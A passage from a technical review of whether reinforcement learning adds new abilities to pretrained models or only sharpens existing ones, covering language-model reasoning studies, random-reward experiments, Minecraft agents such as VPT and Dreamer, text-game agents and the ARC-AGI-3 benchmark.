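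In 2025, a group at Nvidia presented ProRL as evidence that long reinforcement learning runs can expand what a model can do. Four of them also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*. ProRL uses GRPO with a KL penalty and periodically resets the reference model so training can continue without the policy settling too early. The group argued that sharpening mainly appears in subjects where the starting model is already well trained, and that other subjects leave more room for expansion.

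Wu and colleagues found some support for this view. On three kinds of puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of attempts they tried. Of the 48 questions the second version gained, 39 were outside mathematics, but it also lost 113 questions outside mathematics, so it had a net loss even there.

With enough attempts, ProRL's starting model matched it on one puzzle and overtook it on another. On a difficult graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of the questions in one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% in one attempt and the starting model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and ProRL solved 30%.

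Losing a solution that the model produces once in several thousand attempts makes little difference to someone who asks a question once. The loss could matter more for later training, because training can reinforce a solution only if the model still produces it.

### Sampling more carefully from the base model

If training only sharpens a model, a better way of sampling from the base model might achieve the same improvement. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales the results:

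p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Sharpening one token at a time gives different results from sharpening complete answers. Suppose the base model begins with token A 40% of the time and then always continues in the same way. It begins with token B 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among six continuations, so each complete answer starting with B has a probability of 10%. Raising the token probabilities to the fourth power makes B the first token 84% of the time. Raising the probabilities of complete answers to the fourth power instead makes A the first token 98% of the time, because the one answer starting with A is four times as likely as any answer starting with B. According to *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), sharpening complete answers generally favours tokens that lead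 to a few very likely continuations over tokens that lead to many mediocre ones.

Calculating the power distribution exactly would require the probability of every possible answer. Karan and Du instead start with a draft, repeatedly propose new versions of parts of it, and accept or reject each change according to the probabilities of the old and new answers. Their method uses no rewards and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They report that single answers produced this way are as accurate as those from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes more accurate. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduced a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

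*What RL Brings to Reasoning* later reported less favourable results from applying Karan and Du's method to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. The method scored 13.75% on AIME 2025, compared with 13.33% for always choosing the most likely token, and 10.00% on 90 older AIME problems, compared with 11.11%. On AIME, 22.4% of its answers never reached a conclusion, compared with 12.2% with ordinary sampling, and more of its answers ended in repetition.

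When careful sampling matches the accuracy of reinforcement learning, the base model already had enough knowledge to reach that accuracy. Reinforcement learning may still have improved the model in a different way, since two methods can reach the same score by solving different problems. Careful sampling also depends on correct answers being among the base model's more likely ones, while a reward can reinforce a correct answer that is less likely than a wrong one.

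### Training on random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about which answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

In plain REINFORCE, random rewards should have no effect on average. The average update is the product of the average of R − b and the average of ∇ log π, and the latter is zero. Something other than the reward must therefore have produced the gain, and researchers have suggested three explanations:

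- PPO-style clipping favours tokens that are already likely, which could strengthen Qwen's habit of reasoning in a style resembling computer code.
- Qwen may have seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the model could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- Stronger models may respond more to random rewards. Supporters of this explanation argue that the effect of clipping is too small to account for the gain, and report improvements in models from other families.

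*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Nearly all the gain from random rewards disappeared on AIME 2025. This fits the second explanation, since that test came after the model's release. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from the close similarity between MATH's training and validation problems. The paper also argues that random rewards combined with clipping mainly change how widely the model spreads its probability.

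Results also depend on the prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a copy of OLMo 2 with random rewards on prompts of random tokens. Final accuracy was very different when the prompts also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction could bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

A gain from random rewards is the clearest example of training that brings out an existing ability, because the model cannot have learned from the reward which answers were right. But the 7.7-point difference on MATH-500 and the results on the clean benchmark suggest that a correct reward adds something more.

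### Combining skills

A model may have all the skills a problem requires but be unable to combine them. Some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can help models combine skills comes from Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, in which models learned to solve problems longer than those they had trained on.

Agents that use tools have another reason to combine skills, because the result of one action may determine the next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), the researchers extend pass@k to cover this. PASS@(k,T) is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt has at most T rounds of interaction with the environment. If c of n recorded attempts with that limit succeeded, the estimate is

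PASS@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With T = 0, the agent cannot use its tool and the measure is ordinary pass@k. More attempts may not make up for a low T. An agent with only one search cannot look up a film's director and then the director's nationality, unless it already knows one of the answers.

Zhai and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already learned to follow instructions. They used 200 questions to train one copy through supervised fine-tuning and another through GRPO, then gave each model 64 attempts at each test problem with up to five rounds of search. The table shows how many of the 100 problems in each category a model solved at least once:

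| Task | Starting model | Fine-tuned | GRPO | Gained and lost with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 and 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 and 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 and 1 |

On the dependent searches, the GRPO agent did about as well as its starting model when each had one attempt, and it moved ahead as the number of attempts grew. This is the opposite of the crossover that Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the agent new capabilities on these tasks.

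The numbers are too small to support that conclusion firmly. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur 22% of the time. The fine-tuned model also solved five more mathematics problems than the starting model, although its training set contained no mathematics, so differences of this size can arise without relevant training. The difference between the two training methods is clearer. On dependent searches, the GRPO agent solved nine problems that the fine-tuned model did not, and the fine-tuned model solved one that the GRPO agent did not. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

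Zhai and colleagues found that GRPO mainly favoured strategies the starting model already used, and that the improvement came more from how the agent used search results than from what it searched for. This seems more like a new combination of existing skills, or a rare combination becoming common, than an entirely new skill.

*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen existing abilities. Its agent started from GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model, and its only tool was document search. Databricks trained it on two kinds of search task: identifying something that meets several conditions, and writing reports from biomedical papers. The agent also improved on four other kinds. It generated its own training questions from the documents, and improved versions of the agent generated the questions for later rounds.

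A model that improves on new tasks after training has learned more than the answers to particular questions. This doesn't by itself show that training added an ability, because training can make an existing search habit more reliable across many tasks. Beating the starting model with fewer attempts doesn't show this either. Suppose the trained model succeeds half the time and the starting model succeeds 5% of the time. The trained model has a 75% chance of solving a problem in two attempts, while the starting model has only a 56% chance in 16. With 28 attempts, the starting model's chance would exceed 75%.

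### Whether fine-tuning comes first

The order of training may explain some of the conflicting results. Bansal and colleagues found both expansion and sharpening in copies of their model saved during pretraining. When they trained a copy directly with GRPO, pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K both rose. When they first fine-tuned the copy on worked solutions, pass@32 rose sharply during fine-tuning and then fell slightly during GRPO, while pass@1 continued to rise.

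They suggest that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions during fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning mainly refined what the model had learned. Without those examples, the model had to find its own solutions. This could help explain why ProRL lost more questions than it gained, because its starting model had already learned to imitate R1's reasoning.

Sharpening can also occur without a separate fine-tuning stage. Yue and colleagues started their mathematics runs directly from base models, and Wu and colleagues did the same in an experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of the model on the same problems, one with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and the other with fine-tuning. With 256 attempts per question, the DAPO copy solved fewer questions than the base model on four of six benchmarks, while the fine-tuned copy solved at least as many as the base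 model on all six. On Minerva, the DAPO copy scored higher than the fine-tuned copy with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but lower with 256 (55.2% to 66.9%).

Several differences between the studies could explain this. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while many of the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found required dozens or hundreds. A small model partway through pretraining also has more left to learn than Qwen2.5 7B, which already solved 96% of MATH-500 problems within 256 attempts. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included enough worked solutions to have much the same effect as fine-tuning.

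Zhai and colleagues' agent had gone through general instruction training, yet its abilities still appeared to expand slightly with reinforcement learning. These results do not fit a simple rule that earlier fine-tuning leads to sharpening. They fit better with the narrower explanation that sharpening follows when a model has already learned from solutions to the same questions.

### Reweighting and discovery

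Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that training creates an ability when it enlarges the model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours the model can practically produce with limited sampling, search and changes to its weights. If training only makes behaviours already in this set more likely, they call it elicitation. They argue that the choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning does not determine which of the two occurs.

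The free-energy view gets its name because the KL-penalized objective has the same form as free energy in physics, which is energy minus temperature times entropy. Under that objective, slightly weakening the penalty can make a rare correct answer more likely than a common wrong one. A model's behaviour can therefore change abruptly, and its benchmark score can jump, even though training has only reweighted answers it could already give.

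Li and Liu describe four situations. In the simplest, the model already behaves as desired most of the time, and training makes it consistent. In the second, the desired behaviour is rare but appears in repeated sampling, and rewards make it common. Li and Liu count both as elicitation. In a harder case, the behaviour requires a long series of unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling almost never produces it. To discover it, the model needs something that changes which attempts it makes, such as search, rewards for intermediate steps, or information from tools. In the last case, neither the examples nor the model's attempts contain the behaviour, so training has nothing to reinforce.

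By this account, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can give a model a new ability, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the starting model usually brings out one it already has. This fits Yue and colleagues' distillation result. It also makes the comparison in Zhai and colleagues' study harder to interpret, because the researchers built the fine-tuning examples from annotations in the question set, and different examples might have given fine-tuning a better result.

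The paper contains no experiments, and Li and Liu do not offer a single way to measure accessible support. Their distinction is also harder to apply to a long training run, because learning to solve easier problems can make the model able to solve harder ones. Each update may only change how likely the current model's existing behaviors are, while the whole run produces behavior that the starting model would almost never have shown.

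### The same question for a blank agent

A network doesn't have an ability just because it has some chance of producing the right outputs. Before training, AlphaGo Zero's network gave every legal move a positive probability, so it could have played a superhuman game by chance. But if a player has 200 legal moves at each of 100 turns, a uniformly random player makes any given sequence of choices with a probability of about 10⁻²³⁰. Training therefore added the ability to play Go rather than bringing out an existing one.

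Reinforcement learning adds most of the abilities of an agent trained from scratch, judging by what the untrained network would do in a realistic number of attempts. An untrained network would almost never tunnel through the wall in Breakout, so that behaviour must have come from training. The network's architecture can make some things easier to learn, but it contains no knowledge of the game to bring out.

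If a task is easy enough, training can appear only to bring out existing abilities even when the agent started with none. Suppose an agent that knows nothing about mazes solves a small one through random actions once in 100 attempts. Its pass@1000 is already nearly 100%, so training can raise its pass@1 but barely change its pass@1000. A high pass@k before training therefore does not always show that an agent already had a skill, because random behaviour sometimes succeeds.

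Yue and colleagues suggest that pretrained models might be harder to improve beyond their starting abilities than game-playing agents because the prior that lets a language model find rewards at all also keeps most of its attempts close to familiar reasoning. Attempts that depart from familiar reasoning are usually nonsense and receive no reward. They propose better exploration and more interaction with an environment, where the results of an agent's own actions could lead it to solutions it would not otherwise sample.

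## What pretraining contributes in open-world environments

An open-world environment has more possible goals, objects and actions than anyone can list in advance, and it doesn't specify what the agent has to achieve, as a mathematics problem or a bug report does. A common test case is Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools in an endless landscape of blocks. To earn much reward in Minecraft, an agent has to recognize what is in front of it, choose a worthwhile goal and carry out the steps in a workable order.

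Pretraining might teach an agent what objects are and do, which goals are worth trying, how to split a long task into steps, or how to follow instructions. It might also help more generally, by making the network better at processing sequences of any kind. Some experiments can at least partly separate these contributions by removing or adding one kind of prior knowledge at a time.

### A video game without familiar objects

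The cleanest removal experiment used people. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a platform game in which a small figure has to take a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They modelled it on Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game in which early agents trained from scratch scored nothing. Players received no information about the goal. The researchers then made versions that hid some of the clues people normally rely on, while keeping the layout, the reward and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version:

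| Change to the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects look like plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Textures fill the empty space, which hides platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
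| The same textures, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks sit among many decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues to objects are gone | 20 minutes | 40 |

Knowing what a key looks like saved players about two and a half minutes. Being able to distinguish objects from the background mattered more, because people consider anything that stands out worth visiting. When decoys hid the objects, players no longer knew where to explore next.

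Recognizing objects also helped people split the task into steps. In the original game, nearly everyone took the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first.

Plain blocks and busy textures might have made the game harder to see as well as harder to understand. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent from scratch on similar versions of a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for it. Hiding the meanings, the objects or the platforms made no significant difference to the agent, which had no prior knowledge of them. It needed nearly twice as many steps only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network treats similar patterns similarly. The step counts are averaged only over runs in which the agent finished the game. In an earlier pair of games,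 the agent took about 4 million actions with or without familiar pictures, while people took about 3,000 with them and 6,500 without.

People needed far fewer actions than the agent even when the pictures meant nothing to them, so they must have brought other knowledge too. Turning gravity sideways or reversing the arrow keys raised the time for the full game to about three minutes. Gravity and the keys still worked normally in the version without any visual clues to objects. When these were changed in that version too, even the researchers struggled to finish the game, despite having played it hundreds of times.

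Much of this knowledge doesn't come from language. Dubey and colleagues point out that by about two months of age, before they can talk, infants expect objects to move as connected wholes. A language model trained on many descriptions of keys opening doors may still be unable to find the key in a picture. For an agent that plays a game from screen images, video might therefore be a better source of prior knowledge than text.

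### Learning to play Minecraft from video

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) tested what pretraining contributes in Minecraft. The prior came from video, not text. The main models learned to predict human players' next actions and could not take written instructions.

Online videos show what happens on the screen but not which keys the player pressed, so the researchers had to recover the actions first:

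1. They hired people to play and recorded about 2,000 hours of video together with every key press and mouse movement.
2. They trained a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting an action in advance, because the later frames show its result. The network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly.
3. They used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video.
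4. They trained a second network to predict each labelled action from the current and earlier frames alone.

The last step minimizes −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), where o is a frame and a is an action. This loss has the same form as next-token prediction, with actions in place of tokens. The resulting policy can play the game directly.

The agent used a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second, as a person would, so even simple tasks are hard to complete by chance. Collecting a log takes 60 attack actions in a row when the player is already facing a tree. A random policy that attacks half the time has a 1/2⁶⁰ chance of doing this, or about one in a billion billion.

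After pretraining, the model could chop trees, swim, hunt animals and turn logs into planks. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the hired players, and got no further in the game's sequence of tools. Without further training, models made crafting tables only when they had learned from more than 5,000 hours of video, and they made stone tools only after the full 70,000 hours and some fine-tuning.

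### From crafting tables to diamond tools

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to teach the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world. This requires a long series of items, including planks, a crafting table, wooden and stone pickaxes, a furnace, iron and finally diamonds. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. The algorithm was phasic policy gradient, a version of PPO that gets more use out of each batch of experience. Most of the difference in the results came from the starting model and a KL term that held the policy near it:

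| Starting model | KL term | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | Almost no reward, and no reliable way of collecting logs |
| Pretrained on video | Yes | Learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, with a reward of about 13 |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned on videos of the early game | Yes | Made diamond pickaxes in 2.5% of episodes, with a reward of about 25 |
| The same fine-tuned model | No | Learned only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

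The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and collected diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for people with the same goal and time limit. People made a diamond pickaxe more often than the agent did, in 12% of episodes.

The agent pretrained only on the general videos got stuck at smelting iron ore in a furnace. Baker and colleagues think it smelted too rarely, even with the right materials, to learn the behaviour through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on early-game videos made existing behaviours more common but produced no new ones. The model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks as before. The agent could then practise the later steps more often, which may explain why it got past smelting iron.

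Reinforcement learning added a great deal to this prior. Without it, the early-game model never got beyond a crafting table, so a diamond pickaxe was practically out of reach. The reward let the model learn to make one item at a time, each making the next possible, until it could make the pickaxe.

Baker and colleagues also did some of the planning for the agent. They worked backwards from the diamond pickaxe to list the items a player needs, then set a reward for each one, with larger rewards for later items. The agent still had to learn how to get from one item to the next, and hired players often took more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. The rewards sometimes encouraged the wrong behavior. The fastest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe, but this leaves behind the crafting table that the agent needs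 for its next tool.

### What the KL term protected

In VPT, the KL term protected skills that the agent had no reason to use yet, whereas in RLHF it usually stops a model from drifting into answers that exploit the reward model. The pretraining data showed players using furnaces, but an agent that is still learning to collect wood gets no reward for knowing how to use one. Thousands of updates from collecting wood can erase that knowledge before the agent obtains any iron ore. Without the KL term, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes, even with the best of five learning rates.

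This result limits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that a model forgets little when it trains on its own attempts. VPT trained on its own attempts, but this could not preserve a skill that did not appear in them.

The KL term also replaced PPO's usual entropy bonus, because acting more randomly is nearly useless with a mouse and keyboard. When the agent has not yet learned what to do, the KL term makes it act more like a human player. People often do things that lead to new situations, so imitating them is a much better way to find the next reward.

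Baker and colleagues multiplied the term's weight by 0.9995 after each round of training. Over about 4,000 rounds, the weight fell from 0.2 to about 0.03, so the reward increasingly shaped the agent's behaviour. The agent lost other skills as a result. *GROOT* (2023), a paper about another Minecraft agent, describes the diamond-mining version of VPT as having lost most of its abilities outside that task.

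### Finding diamonds from scratch

An agent without pretraining has also found diamonds in Minecraft. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which starts from random weights and learns without any human play. As it explores, it trains a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action. Its policy then trains on sequences of about 15 steps generated by the world model, and a value network estimates the rewards that would come after those steps.

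Sparse rewards are slow to learn from because they provide so little information, and the world model helps with this shortage. An hour in Minecraft may bring only a few rewards, but every frame gives the model something to predict. Performance fell sharply across a set of test tasks when image reconstruction no longer shaped the world model, and much less when reward prediction no longer did. DreamerV3 therefore learns mostly as a language model does in pretraining, except that it has to collect its own data.

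All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. PPO and two other algorithms, IMPALA and Rainbow, never found one in the same set-up. But finding a diamond once is much easier than finding one reliably, and at the end of training DreamerV3 succeeded in only 0.4% of episodes. The two projects also set their agents rather different tasks:

| | VPT with reinforcement learning | DreamerV3 |
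|---|---|---|
| Human play before training | 70,000 hours of labelled video | None |
| Experience during reinforcement learning | 16.8 billion frames | 100 million steps |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard, including dragging items in menus | A short list of actions, with ready-made crafting commands |
| Reward | 15 kinds of item, worth more near the end | 1 point for each of 12 items, plus a tiny reward for health |
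| Length of an episode | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% |

VPT used about 168 times as much experience as DreamerV3 in reinforcement learning alone, so it used more experience overall despite its pretraining. Hafner and colleagues also compare their single GPU, which ran for nine days, with 720 GPUs for VPT, also for nine days, but the VPT figure is for its video pretraining. VPT's reinforcement learning took about six days on 80 GPUs, along with 56,719 processors that mostly ran the game.

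The controls may account for much of the difference between the two randomly initialized agents. In DreamerV3's version of the game, the agent doesn't have to hold down a key for a long time to break a block. With these easier controls, even PPO from random weights collected an average of about 5 of the 12 items. VPT's randomly initialized agent, which used mouse and keyboard controls, could not reliably collect the first item. The algorithms and episode lengths also differed, but much of what VPT learned from video was probably motor skill, such as how long to keep hitting a tree.

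Both projects gave their agents a list of intermediate items to collect. DreamerV3's agents learned from scratch how to make each item, which is impressive, but they did not have to discover that items such as a furnace or an iron pickaxe were worth pursuing as goals.

### Video as knowledge of how the world responds

DreamerV3 had to learn from its own play how Minecraft works. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned this from recordings. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it without letting it play the game at all during training:

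1. A world model learned to predict the next frames of recorded play. Most of its knowledge could come from videos without action labels, and it needed only a small amount of labelled video to learn what the controls do.
2. The researchers added a policy and a reward predictor, which learned from the recordings how people act in each task and what earns a reward.
3. Reinforcement learning improved the policy on sequences that the world model imagined.

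Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning from recordings alone. It lacked its predecessor's easier controls and needed more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions to obtain a diamond. The researchers report that it did substantially better than the version of VPT that learned only by imitation, while using a hundredth of the data.

VPT learns from gameplay video to predict what a player would do next, while Dreamer 4 uses similar video to learn a world model, which predicts how the game will respond to an action. An agent can use the world model to try something that no player in the recordings did and see whether it works, as long as the model's prediction is right. In an environment where mistakes can do serious damage, such as a robot's workplace, this could matter more than a good first guess about how to act.

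Dreamer 4 also relied on human behaviour, using a KL term to keep its policy close to the one it had learned by imitation. The term worked in the opposite direction from VPT's. VPT averages over the pretrained policy's actions, so the penalty is large when the agent stops doing something that players often do. Dreamer 4 instead penalizes actions that players rarely take, because it averages over the agent's own actions. VPT's agent needed to keep skills for later, whereas an agent that trains in imagination has more reason to avoid strange actions, because the world model's training data contains few examples of their results.

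In the last stage, the researchers updated only the small networks that choose actions and estimate value, and kept the large world model fixed. Training the whole network improved results only slightly more. Most of what the agent needed was already in the pretrained network, as with language models that learn from rewards through very small updates.

### Goals, plans and instructions from language

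VPT learned from video how to carry out actions, but it could not follow instructions. *GROOT* describes how STEVE-1, an agent built on VPT, added this ability. STEVE-1's developers first trained VPT to pursue a goal given as a short video clip, then trained a second model to turn written instructions into such goals. STEVE-1 can follow many open-ended instructions, but only for short tasks, such as collecting wood. Being able to follow instructions does not give it a plan for a longer task, such as obtaining a diamond.

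Voyager, an agent from 2023, had roughly the opposite strengths to DreamerV3. It used a language model with fixed weights and, according to Hafner and colleagues, reached items about as far along Minecraft's sequence of tools as DreamerV3 did. A language model is trained on a lot of text about which Minecraft tools come first, so it can choose a sensible next goal without any rewards. But Voyager acted through high-level actions from a library of scripts that programmers had written for Minecraft, so it did not have to learn to hold down a mouse button for three seconds.

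Voyager therefore shows how much a pretrained language model can help with choosing goals and ordering steps when it doesn't have to learn how to move. It is weak evidence about reinforcement learning because it didn't use rewards to update the language model. An agent that relies on a fixed model also can't correct the model's errors about a particular world by practising there.

### PriorZero

In *PriorZero*, Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026) combined a language prior with learning from rewards. Their agent has a pretrained language model with 3 billion parameters and a world model trained from scratch. They tested it on text adventure games, including Zork I, which CALM also played. The games supplied a list of valid commands at each step, so the agent did not have to find commands that worked.

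To choose a command, PriorZero uses a tree search like AlphaGo Zero's. It does not know the rules of the game, so the search looks ahead inside the learned world model. The language model influences only the first move of each search:

P(a) = (1 − α) · π_world(a) + α · π_language(a)

Here π_world is the world model's own policy and α is 0.5. If the world model gives "west" a probability of 0.1 and the language model gives it 0.8, the search starts with a probability of 0.45 for "west" and explores that direction much more. The world model still predicts the consequences of each command, so the search can still choose a different command if one that sounds sensible achieves nothing.

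Xiong and colleagues leave the language model out of the later moves because it would have no text to read. Those moves take place in imagined states, which exist only as lists of numbers inside the world model.

In one recorded game, the agent kept walking north into a closet and south out of it. The world model still favoured going north. The language model, which had the recent history in its input, put most of its probability on going west, back to the hallway, and the search, which combined the two models, broke the loop. Common sense can help in this way early on, before an agent has learned which places are dead ends.

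The language model also learns from the game. The researchers alternated 2,000 updates of the world model with 200 PPO updates of the language model, using the advantage

A = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · v(zₜ₊ₙ) − v(zₜ)

where z is the world model's internal description of the state and v is its estimate of future reward. The world model in this way acts as the value network for the language model, and the language model gets a useful signal after a few steps instead of waiting for the end of the game.

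Xiong and colleagues compared PriorZero with UniZero, the same kind of search and world model without the language prior, on four games with three random seeds each. PriorZero reached high scores sooner in two of the games and finished higher in Zork I. In a detective game, UniZero did well at first, but PriorZero eventually overtook it. The researchers also removed parts of the system:

- **A fixed language model** helped early in training, including in Zork I, but progress then levelled off at a lower score.
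- **Training the language model from the very start** led to a collapse in Zork I, because the world model's value estimates were still mostly noise.
- **Removing the search** led to a collapse in both games they tried.

Of these, the fixed model is the most informative for an open world. General knowledge helped in choosing what to try first but was a poor guide to what works in one particular game. These comparisons are rough because the versions that failed ran with only one random seed.

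The prior made less difference in BabyAI, a family of grid worlds with written instructions. Averaged over 18 levels, PriorZero ended at 0.82 and UniZero at 0.79. The whole gap comes from one level, SynthLoc, where PriorZero scored 0.96 and UniZero learned nothing useful. If UniZero scored zero on that level, it averaged about 0.84 on the other 17, compared with 0.81 for PriorZero. The language prior seems to have helped the agent follow a kind of instruction that it could not learn to follow by trial and error, without helping overall on the other levels. The actions in this test were already high-level, such as "go to red ball 1", which left less room for prior knowledge to help.

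### When the pretraining has nothing to do with the task

So far, the pretraining data has been clearly related to the task. *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Reid, Yamada and Gu, 2022) instead used language models to control simulated robots that run, hop or walk, which an encyclopedia can't teach.

Their agents learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts, so they did no exploring. The method, called a Decision Transformer, writes each attempt as a sequence:

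R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here, s is the robot's state, a is its action, and R is the total reward still to come. The network learns to predict the actions. To get good behaviour from the trained network, the user starts the sequence with a high R, and the network continues with actions that were followed by high rewards in the recordings.

Reid and colleagues compared networks with different kinds of pretraining. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert behaviour:

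| Pretraining | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 74.7 |
| Wikipedia text | 78.3 |
| GPT-2's general web text | 80.1 |
| Captions matched with images (CLIP's text network) | 76.3 |
| Images, one pixel at a time (ImageGPT) | 3.7 |

The network pretrained on Wikipedia also learned faster than a network of the same size without pretraining. On the walking robot, training took 43 minutes instead of 3 hours and 14 minutes. GPT-2 took 1 hour and 27 minutes, even though it was 144 times as large as either network.

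The gain in score is less certain than the gain in speed. The average covers nine combinations of robot and recordings, and one of them, the hopping robot with medium-quality recordings, accounted for over 40% of the improvement from pretraining on Wikipedia. The researchers also took the scores without pretraining from an earlier paper. Their own networks had extra training objectives that encouraged them to reuse what they had learned from language, and these could have produced some of the improvement.

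If the gain is real, knowledge about the world probably does not explain it. In text, some earlier items matter a great deal for what comes next and most matter little. A network that has learned to find the relevant ones may be able to apply that skill to robot movements. Later work got similar gains from pretraining on synthetic data, which also suggests that the facts in Wikipedia were not the cause. However, the failure of ImageGPT shows that practice on any long sequence is not enough.

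This kind of general skill probably explains only a small part of the results in open worlds. It raised the robots' scores by about four or five points. In Minecraft, an agent pretrained on video made diamond tools, while one without that pretraining could hardly collect wood. Content also mattered in Carta and colleagues' grid world, where replacing the commands with synonyms removed most of the trained agent's success.

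Reid and colleagues trained their networks on recordings that already contained rewarded behaviour, so pretraining could only help the networks learn from it. An agent in Minecraft has to produce rewarded behaviour before it can learn from it, and pretraining also affects what it tries. To separate these two effects in an open world, researchers could pretrain one agent on Minecraft videos and another on an equal amount of unrelated or synthetic data, then give both the same reinforcement learning. If the second agent still failed to collect logs, better sequence processing could not be the main reason for VPT's success.

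## Where prior knowledge misleads or limits the agent

The probabilities of an agent's actions add up to 1, so pretraining can make some actions more likely only by making others less likely. Suppose an agent has seven actions and needs a particular one to make progress. A random agent tries it about once in seven attempts, while a pretrained agent that gives it a probability of 0.001 tries it about once in a thousand. Dubey and colleagues found a similar effect in people, who took longer on a video game when its objects looked misleading than when they were plain blocks.

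A prior that helps an agent early in training can also harm it later. The agent may stop exploring once a familiar action earns some reward, or it may keep using human methods when better ones exist.

### Games that come without instructions

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 gives an agent few chances to use knowledge from text. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games, of which 110 are private. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable objects such as door keys, and they avoid conventions such as green for "go". The designers assume only that a player understands objects, simple geometry, simple physics such as bouncing, and the idea that some objects pursue goals.

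Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. It then scored AI agents on how few actions they needed:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the agent's number of actions and h is a typical number for people who completed the level. The score for a level can go slightly above 100%. An official run ends a level after five times the median human number of actions. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. An agent that completes only the first two levels, with twice as many actions as people need, scores 5% on that game.

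At the release in March 2026, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 games used for testing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. If every game had five levels, an agent could reach about 0.5% by completing only the first level of four games at human speed.

These scores alone do not show that the models' prior knowledge misled them, because useless prior knowledge would give the same result. The foundation's tests with a harness (a program around the model that supplies things like tools and strategies) are a little more informative. In one game, a hand-built harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1%, so the model could evidently read the grid and carry out a winning strategy but did not find one unaided. In another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. *DiG-bench* (2026) locates the difficulty more cleanly. Its games run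 in text, which removes most of the visual problem, and it compares progress with and without the rules.

### The small agent that won the preview contest

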